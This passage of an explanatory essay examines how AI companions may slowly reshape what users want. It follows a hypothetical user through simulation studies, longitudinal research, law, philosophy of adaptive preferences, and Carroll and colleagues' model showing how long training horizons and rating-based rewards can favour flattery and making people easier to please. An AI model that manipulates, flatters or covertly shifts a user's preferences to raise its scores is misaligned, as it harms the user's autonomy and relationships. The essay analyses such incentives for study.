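4. A model acting as director adjusts the user's state of mind in response to the conversation, for example by raising their separation anxiety. Each variable runs from 0 to 1 and can move by up to 0.2 a day.

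Afterwards, GPT-4.1 reads the transcripts and scores each day from 0 (dangerous) to 4 (excellent). If a day scores 0 or 1, it searches earlier days for replies that led to the problem and takes a point off each. A reply on day 2 that looked harmless can therefore lose a point because of what followed on day 5, which is impossible in a test of single conversations. Three experts rescored 100 conversations without seeing the original scores, and their agreement with GPT-4.1 was substantial.

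Shen and colleagues then calculated the share of trials in which the average score so far was at least as high as the score on day 1. By day 30 this share had fallen to between 37.5 per cent (MiniMax-M2.5) and 55.6 per cent (GPT-4o). The share hardly fell after day 20, so they conclude that a test needs about 20 days, or 140 turns, to give a stable estimate, and that shorter tests make assistants look safer than they are.

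However, this measure can fall even if an assistant's behaviour never gets worse. For example, an assistant might score 4 on a random 60 per cent of days and 2 on the others, from the first day to the last. A trial that starts with a 4 would count as below its starting score from its first bad day onwards, while a trial that starts with a 2 could never drop below it. The share of trials at or above their starting score would be 100 per cent on day 1, 76 per cent on day 2, 48 per cent on day 5 and 41 per cent on day 10, before settling at 40 per cent. The curve would look much like those Shen and colleagues found.

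The results for GPT-5 fit this explanation. It had the highest average safety score of the six models but the second-lowest share of trials that kept up with day 1, perhaps because a model that starts near the top has more room to fall. The curves are good evidence that one day's score is a poor guide to a month's average, but only weak evidence that assistants get worse over time. The average score for each day would be a better test of decline, because random variation wouldn't push it steadily down.

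The average scores are more relevant to Ruth. With simulated users aged 19 to 29, the models averaged 1.92 out of 4 for encouraging independence and 2.06 for helping the user connect with other people. A 2 means a vague reply that breaks no rule. All six models were weak at helping people connect, even with the least vulnerable users.

### What simulated users can't reveal

Min, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering Is Not Enough*, built 1,584 simulated users from chatbot histories donated by 22 people, varying the users' tone and level of health knowledge. Each simulated user had 60 sessions with an assistant that had memory. In most runs, the researchers inserted a crisis involving suicidal thoughts, self-harm or anxiety halfway through.

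The assistant rarely gave plainly bad advice. But it often recommended steps before the user was ready for them, especially when recovery had stalled, and it often didn't follow up or help plan what to do next, which clinicians would expect it to do. Checking each answer separately for harmful content would find little wrong, because that kind of check doesn't catch a missing follow-up question. Leaving the friend out of Ruth's weekend suggestions is the same kind of omission.

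This simulation is good for showing what an assistant does over many sessions, but it can't measure how the assistant changes someone. The simulated user's recovery follows scripts that the software picks at random, so nothing the assistant writes can affect it. In the simulation by Shen and colleagues, the user does change, but a language model determines how much. If that model overestimates how quickly people become dependent, the results will be exaggerated too. A variable can cross its full scale in five days, so day 20 of the simulation need not match day 20 for a real person.

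Simulated users also behave differently from real ones. *TRACER* (2026) asked people to read two conversations, one with a real user and one with a simulated user, and pick out the real one. They were right more than 98 per cent of the time when a general-purpose language model played the user. The simulated users were too tidy and too cooperative, and they gave too much information at once. A simulated Ruth might therefore accept suggestions more readily than the real one would, which would exaggerate the assistant's influence.

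When a model trained specifically to imitate users played the user, people were right 49.5 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. Min and colleagues had similar success, with reviewers judging 87.9 per cent of their simulated messages to be in keeping with the user, compared with 88.0 per cent of the user's real messages. But these checks compared single conversations and single messages. A simulator could pass both and still change over six months in a way that no person would.

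Mitchell and colleagues add that simulations become less realistic as they get longer, and can't reveal risks that are missing from the data used to train the simulator. Nobody has yet measured what a year with an assistant does to a preference like Ruth's, so a language model can't have learned much about it. Simulation is therefore most useful for finding behaviour in assistants that researchers should then test on people.

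### Following real people for longer

Research on real people has rarely traced change as it happens. *A Structured Survey of Longitudinal Studies on Social AI Companions* (Pi and Hunter, 2026) reviewed 17 longitudinal studies of AI companions. Most of the papers describe their study as longitudinal, but none defines the term. Few track how people's behaviour or well-being changes during the study, and the rest only compare the beginning with the end. Two measurements, as in the ChatGPT trial, can't show whether a change is speeding up or levelling off.

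Pi and Hunter also found that researchers have hardly studied whether companions gradually replace human relationships or add to them, which is the main question about Ruth. They call for clearer criteria for longitudinal research, more varied participants, and study plans that researchers register in advance.

A company could run the trial that outside researchers struggle to afford. For a year, it could keep a few thousand randomly chosen users on a version without memory, or with a cooler manner. Every month it could ask them, and a group using the ordinary version, whom they would tell first about something like a rent increase. People would be using the assistant for their own purposes, so the loops that depend on free use could operate. Mitchell and colleagues warn that people who know researchers are logging their conversations may behave differently, but hiding the trial from them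 would mean experimenting on their personal lives without consent. The trial would also compare one version of the assistant with another, not with life without an assistant.

Chat logs already cover long periods and very large numbers of people, and they are well suited to studying the assistant's behavior. A researcher could count how often it mentioned other people in its answers to Ruth, and check whether the count fell as her profile grew. The logs are less reliable as evidence about Ruth herself. If she writes about her friends less in December than in January, she may be seeing less of them, or she may still be happily seeing them but not asking for advice. Companies own most of these records, and users often put things in them that they never expected a researcher to read.

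Logs are much stronger evidence when a company randomly assigns users to different versions of an assistant. If it releases a new version to a random half of its users first, researchers can compare how the two groups' conversations develop until everyone has it. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) also recommends monitoring products across sessions while people use them, and setting rules in advance for when to step in. One response it lists is to suspend updates to the system's stored information. For Ruth, the assistant would stop adding to its notes about her until someone had reviewed what was happening.

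### Slow harm in law

In December 2025, China's internet regulator proposed rules for human-like AI services, and China adopted a final version in 2026. Under the draft, providers should assess how dependent their users had become and intervene if someone showed signs of addiction, which would require looking at a user's behaviour over many sessions. The draft also proposed a reminder to take a break after two hours of continuous use. This covers only a single session, so Ruth, who talks to her assistant for ten minutes at a time, would never see it.

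The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, bans AI systems that distort people's behaviour through manipulation, deception or the exploitation of certain vulnerabilities in ways likely to cause significant harm. A recital, part of the introductory text that helps courts interpret the law, includes "harms that may be accumulated over time". The ban can apply even if the company did not intend the harm. But an assistant that is merely kind and always available may not count as manipulative, and Ruth's loss of contact with her friends may not count as significant harm.

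The ban on manipulative techniques also applies only if the techniques lead someone to make a decision they would not otherwise have made. A regulator who wanted to bring a case about Ruth would therefore need evidence of what she would have decided without the assistant. Neither tests of single conversations nor her chat logs can provide that evidence.

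## Is it wrong for an assistant to change what someone wants?

Even if a regulator could prove that Ruth's assistant had led her to take three fewer of every ten troubles to her friends, the regulator would still have to decide whether this was bad for her. In December Ruth might say she is calmer than she was in January, no longer wears her friends out with every quarrel, and is glad she changed. People who think a long relationship with an assistant can rightly change someone would take that answer seriously.

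### How the people close to us change us

We expect other people to change what we want over the years. A good teacher can make a pupil who found poetry dull want to read it for the rest of her life. A man may come to love hill walking because his wife does, and it would be odd to judge their marriage by how well it served the preferences he had on their wedding day. Lee and colleagues summarise research on the ways couples influence each other. These include expressing worry and setting an example, as well as encouraging and reminding, which an assistant can also do.

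Some users describe changes like these. On Valentine's Day in 2025, Chris Smith, the trucking manager who credits his ChatGPT companion with making him a better partner, went into his backyard to photograph the moon with it. Jones reports that Smith planned to spend Valentine's Day in 2026 with his girlfriend and has given up dates with the companion. Abbey uses her companion to act out what a healthy relationship looks like, and hopes this will prepare her for another relationship with a human. Two of the 13 people Lee and colleagues interviewed said an AI system had helped them recognise that they were neurodivergent (having a condition such as autism or ADHD).

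People who are happy with a companion may be more willing to talk about it. But if even some of these accounts are accurate, some of these people would be worse off if their assistant had never changed them. Carroll and colleagues point out that changing people may be the main purpose of a tutoring system or a therapy chatbot.

The comparison with friends has limits. Ruth and her friends influence one another, and a friend may lose patience or tell her she is wrong. Her friends also disagree with one another, so they don't all influence her in the same way. Millions of people may use the same assistant, and the company that runs it can change its manner overnight. The company also usually gains when people use it more. An assistant's influence therefore lacks some of the checks on a friend's, though this doesn't make every change wrong.

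### Learning to want something new

In *The Problem of Self-Creation* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard describes a puzzle about people who try to change their own values. If the new values follow from the old ones, the person hasn't really changed. If they don't, nothing she cared about before could have led her to them, so it is hard to see how the change could be her own doing.

Callard answers that people work their way gradually into new values, an activity she calls aspiration. A review of her book *Aspiration* in *The Philosophical Quarterly* gives the example of Gina, a student considering a music appreciation class. Gina doesn't much value classical music, but she has glimpsed its worth and is dissatisfied with her own tastes. She can't say exactly what she hopes to gain, because if she knew, she would already value it.

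Callard thinks Gina acts on a proleptic reason, one that partly appeals to Gina as she is now and partly reflects the person she is trying to become. In *Proleptic Reasons*, Callard argues that learning to value something new can't be explained as satisfying the values one already has. If Callard is right, a teacher or assistant who only gave Gina what she already liked would fail her.

Another philosopher, L. A. Paul, has written about experiences that change people in ways they can't foresee. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* explains that people can learn what such an experience is like, such as falling in love for the first time, only by having it, and that it also changes things such as their core preferences and goals. Rushton discusses Paul's book in *Reading L.A. Paul's Transformative Experience* and presents the idea that people live authentically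 partly by discovering what their choices do to them, even when those choices bring hardship.

Both accounts support the view that someone can rightly come to want things she didn't want before, but they are mainly about people who take part in the change. The Philosophers' Magazine's review *Aspiration* explains that Callard treats changing one's values as an extended activity rather than a single decision. Abbey fits this description well, since she is working towards a relationship she can't yet manage. Ruth opened the app for help with a letter to her landlord, and she neither chose to confide less in her friends nor worked towards it. People drift into good friendships in the same way, so the change isn't necessarily bad, but Ruth can't defend it as something she set out to do.

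### Is it enough that Ruth approves afterwards?

One possible test is that a change is acceptable if the person endorses it afterwards. The change in Gina would pass if the class left her loving music and glad of it, even though the class didn't serve her earlier tastes.

Legal scholars have used a similar test for nudges, which steer people's choices without forbidding anything. The test is whether a nudge makes people better off as they themselves judge it. In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, Cass Sunstein (2017) finds the test fairly clear when people already know what they want, or want to do something but lack the self-control. It works, for example, when an assistant reminds Ruth to ring a friend because she asked it to. The test becomes ambiguous when people would be content with either of two outcomes, or when the nudge itself produces the preference they use to judge it.

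Paul and Sunstein (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *As Judged by Themselves* about life-changing choices, where people may be happy whichever way they choose. Ruth might be content in December whether she had spent the year confiding in the assistant or ringing her friends. She would endorse either year after living it, so we can't use her endorsement to judge which was better.

The classic objection to relying on later approval comes from the social theorist Jon Elster. His *Sour Grapes* (1983, reissued in 2016) discusses the fable of a fox that can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. If only the fox's preferences matter, keeping the grapes from him does him no harm, since he doesn't want them. But he thinks they are sour only because he can't have them. Elster calls preferences that adjust in this way to what is possible "adaptive preferences". The opening pages of the reissue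 add that if people's preferences could adapt without limit, whatever we did would satisfy them, so we couldn't use their satisfaction to decide what to do.

Ruth could easily end up like the fox. If her friends have stopped ringing by December, she may decide that she never much liked talking to them about her troubles. The assistant would then have helped put her friends out of reach and changed both what she wants and the judgment by which she approves of it all. The endorsement test becomes circular, and an assistant that changed people more thoroughly would pass it more easily. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes the same complaint about developers who aim only to satisfy the preferences people express, arguing that this aim can't distinguish a system that respects people's agency from one that wins their compliance by shaping what they want.

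One reply is that adapting is often sensible. Bruckner's *In defense of adaptive preferences* argues that many preferences other philosophers have dismissed as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing. If two of Ruth's friends have moved abroad, learning to enjoy quiet evenings may be the best thing she can do. It would also be too strict to trust only a judgment that nobody has influenced. Our parents and teachers shaped the judgment we use when we approve of them, so by that standard nobody could endorse their own education.

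A better reply has to separate influences that spoil a person's judgment from those that don't. Ben Colburn's *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (2011) starts from the philosopher Gerald Dworkin's theory that people are autonomous if they can reflect on their desires and accept or change them in light of their deeper preferences. The philosopher Marilyn Friedman objected with the case of a woman whose upbringing taught her to obey her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, but she also wants to be rid of such disobedient wishes. If she reflected, she would side with obedience, yet few of us would think that this made her more autonomous.

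Colburn therefore requires that a person be disposed to endorse what she values if she reflects on it, and that her reflection be free of what he calls covert influence. An influence is covert if it can explain someone's preference only while it is hidden from her. His example is a cinema that flashes single frames of ice cream during a film. People leave their seats wanting ice cream and believe they want it because it is nice. Someone who learns about the frames must either find another reason for wanting ice cream or disown the wish, so the frames no longer explain her preference.

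This distinction divides up the influences on Ruth:

- The assistant is awake at two in the morning and never gets tired of her. She can know this and prefer it for exactly that reason, so the influence isn't covert.
- The assistant agrees with her more than her behaviour warrants. If this works only because she takes the agreement as an honest opinion, it is covert.
- A note from March causes the assistant to leave her friends out of its weekend suggestions. She doesn't know about this, but the suggestions might appeal to her just as much if she did. It is hidden from her without clearly being covert in Colburn's sense.

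Colburn holds that independent judgment requires freedom from covert influence but leaves open whether that freedom is enough, so the third influence could still be objectionable. The distinction suggests a stronger endorsement test. Someone could tell Ruth how her preference came about, since she probably wouldn't notice by herself, and then ask whether she still wants it.

But Ruth might learn everything and still prefer the assistant because her friendships have lapsed, which is the fox's problem again. People can also keep the results of an influence they dislike, as writers did in a study by Röttger and colleagues.

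### Three judgments of the same year

Carroll and colleagues express the question mathematically in their paper about Bob and the conspiracy theories. Their first example is Alice, who asks an assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. The assistant has to follow either her earlier request or her later one.

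In the usual mathematical model of an AI system that learns from rewards, the system acts, its action changes the state of the world, and a fixed reward function scores the result. Carroll and colleagues add the person's preference state, written θ, which can change in response to what the system does. Every preference state has its own reward function:

- (current world, current θ, action) → (next world, next θ)
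- score of an action = R_θ(action), which depends on the θ used to judge it

If one policy (a rule for choosing actions) is best according to every set of preferences the person could have, choosing a policy is easy. Otherwise, someone has to decide which set of preferences to use when evaluating each moment.

This example uses invented numbers. In each half of the year, the assistant either encourages Ruth to talk to her friends or acts as her confidant. Her preference depends only on how many half-years it has acted as her confidant so far, and she scores each half-year out of 10.

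| Half-years with the assistant as confidant | Score for encouraging friends | Score for acting as confidant |
|---|---|---|
| None (Ruth in January) | 4 | 2 |
| One | 8 | 6 |
| Two or more | 1 | 9 |

In January, Ruth prefers that the assistant send her back to her friends, though she rates its responses fairly low whether it does or not. After six months of confiding in it, she trusts it more and rates all its responses higher. After a year, she wants it to be her confidant and dislikes any suggestion that she talk to someone else.

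The assistant can follow four policies over the year. We can score each half of the year by Ruth's preference in January, at the start of that half, or at the end of the year.

| First half, second half | By January preference | By preference at the time | By December preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friends, friends | 4 + 4 = 8 | 4 + 4 = 8 | 4 + 4 = 8 |
| Friends, confidant | 4 + 2 = 6 | 4 + 2 = 6 | 8 + 6 = 14 |
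| Confidant, friends | 2 + 4 = 6 | 2 + 8 = 10 | 6 + 8 = 14 |
| Confidant, confidant | 2 + 2 = 4 | 2 + 6 = 8 | 9 + 9 = 18 |

If the assistant follows her January preference, it will encourage her to see friends all year. If it follows her preference at the time, it will act as her confidant for half a year and then encourage her to see friends. If it follows her December preference, it will act as her confidant all year, which is the policy she would have liked least in January.

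### Why looking further ahead rewards making people easier to please

The policy that scores highest when Ruth rates each half-year by her preferences at the time does worse at first. She gives the first half-year a 2 when it could have been a 4, but her preferences then change and she gives the second half-year an 8. Whether the later gain outweighs the early loss depends on the horizon, which is how far ahead the system counts rewards.

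With a horizon of half a year, the system compares 4 with 2 and encourages her to see her friends. She never changes, so it makes the same choice every time. With a horizon of two half-years, it accepts 2 instead of 4 in the first half-year to get a higher score in the second. With five half-years, the best policy is to act as her confidant throughout, for a total of 2 + 6 + 9 + 9 + 9 = 35. Stopping this after the first half-year would give 2 + 8 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 34, and never influencing her would give 20.

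Carroll and colleagues proved a result for settings in which a person has two possible preference states and can't return to the first after leaving it. Suppose a system scores each moment by the person's current preferences, and its long-run average score would be higher after the switch than the best it could achieve without it. Then, if the time horizon is long enough, every optimal policy causes the switch. Any loss from changing the person happens once, while the gain recurs at every later step. A company that trained an assistant to keep users satisfied for years could create this incentive without meaning to.

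A short horizon prevents some of this, because a system can't learn a ten-step plan if training counts only five steps. But it can reward other kinds of influence. Clickbait gets more clicks today but makes people trust the feed less later, so a system that looks only one step ahead keeps choosing it. Training with a longer horizon can teach the system to avoid clickbait, and Carroll and colleagues report that this was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. They warn that a longer horizon might also let a recommender discover how to make people addicted, and conclude that no choice of horizon is sure to remove every incentive to influence people.

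### Eight ways to choose whose preferences count

Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules for scoring an AI system's behaviour when preferences can change:

1. Real-time reward scores each moment by the preferences the person has at that moment. This is the rule that rewards converting Bob.
2. Final reward scores everything by the preferences the person ends up with. Earlier objections count for nothing, so it can reward manipulation even with a horizon of one step. Carroll and colleagues think standard training on human ratings resembles this rule. People rate an answer after reading it, and flattery or missing information can improve the rating.
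3. Initial reward scores everything by the preferences the person started with. If Bob was already a conspiracy theorist, the system would keep him one, and would draw him back if he lost interest. Asking for his preferences again wouldn't necessarily help, because he would repeat the ones the system had preserved.
4. Natural shifts reward uses the preferences the person would have had at each point without the system. It allows people to change, but it doesn't reward helping them improve on the course they would have taken anyway. It can also still reward unwanted influence.
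5. Constrained real-time reward uses current preferences, but rules out any policy that makes them develop differently from how they would have without the system. In most of the paper's examples, the only policy left is to do nothing.
6. Myopic reward uses current preferences and looks only one step ahead. It still rewards clickbait, and a system that can't plan may be much less useful.
7. Privileged reward uses one preference state that someone has picked as the right one, such as what the person would want with better information. Someone has to make that choice, and a bad choice leads to bad behaviour.
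8. ParetoUD, in which UD stands for "unambiguous desirability", allows a policy only if every preference state the person could reach rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. Among those policies, it picks one that can't be improved for one preference state without making it worse for another. When the preference states disagree strongly, as Bob's do, only doing nothing passes.

The third, fourth and seventh rules share a weakness, which Carroll and colleagues illustrate with Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet. He would be unhappy as one, and he won't try without encouragement. A system that scores everything by his ambition encourages him to become a poet. It keeps encouraging him even after its influence has destroyed that ambition and he hates the life, which he would now score at −10 at every step. The fourth rule gives the same result because Derek would have kept his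 ambition without the system.

Another of the paper's examples suggests that no ninth rule could avoid all these problems by using the scores alone. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While she is tired, she scores a nudge at −100. After exercising, she feels energetic and scores it at +100, even for times when she is tired. Her scores are the same as Bob's, so a rule based only on the scores has to treat the two cases alike. But many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana, though she may have a right to be left alone, and hardly anyone would want a feed to convert Bob.

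Colburn's idea of covert influence may explain the difference. Diana can know exactly how the trainer changed her mood and still be glad of the nudge, but Bob might give up his new beliefs if he learned that he holds them only because a feed kept showing them to him. To apply this idea, however, a system would have to know how each preference came about. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) similarly suggests that systems should follow "legitimate" changes in moral preferences, such as those that come from careful thought, and might ignore others, but that this requires understanding what caused the change.

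### What each rule would ask of an assistant after a year

At the start of the year, Ruth took eight in ten of her troubles to a friend. By the end she took three in ten, and without the assistant she would have taken six. The eight rules differ widely on what her assistant should do the following year.

| Rule | What Ruth's assistant should do from December |
|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Act as her confidant for seven troubles in ten, and make her easier to please if that raises later scores |
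| Final reward | Do whatever will leave her most satisfied at the end of next year, including changing her again |
| Initial reward | Steer her back towards taking eight troubles in ten to friends, whatever she says now |
| Natural shifts reward | Steer her towards six in ten |
| Constrained real-time reward | Have no effect on what she wants, which may mean hardly discussing her life |
| Myopic reward | Give the answer she would like best tonight and ignore its effect on next month |
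| Privileged reward | Follow the preference someone has chosen for her, such as what she would want when rested and well informed |
| ParetoUD | Help only in ways that every Ruth she might become would welcome, such as shortening a letter |

Initial reward requires a dated record of what Ruth wanted in January, which may no longer be in her profile if the assistant keeps rewriting it. Natural shifts reward requires the figure of six in ten, which nobody can observe. The table applies initial reward from January because Ruth began using the assistant then. If the company started from December instead, under initial reward the assistant would have to keep her at three.

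*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) cites a proposal by Kanwal and Tran to treat alignment as regulating how AI systems influence changes in people's preferences. Such regulation would still require a way to decide which changes to allow.

Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another in acceptable ways without a settled theory of whose preferences count. They also note that their model has no direct way to represent a person's preferences about being influenced, and think that adding one might help. Ruth could have told her assistant in January that she wanted to get on better with her sister without losing touch with her friends. It could then have helped her with her sister and checked every few months whether she was still seeing her friends.

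This would suit people like Abbey, who can name what they are working towards, but it would be harder for someone like Gina, who couldn't have said what she hoped to get from the music class. An assistant that promoted only the changes people had asked for in advance might never have suggested the class.
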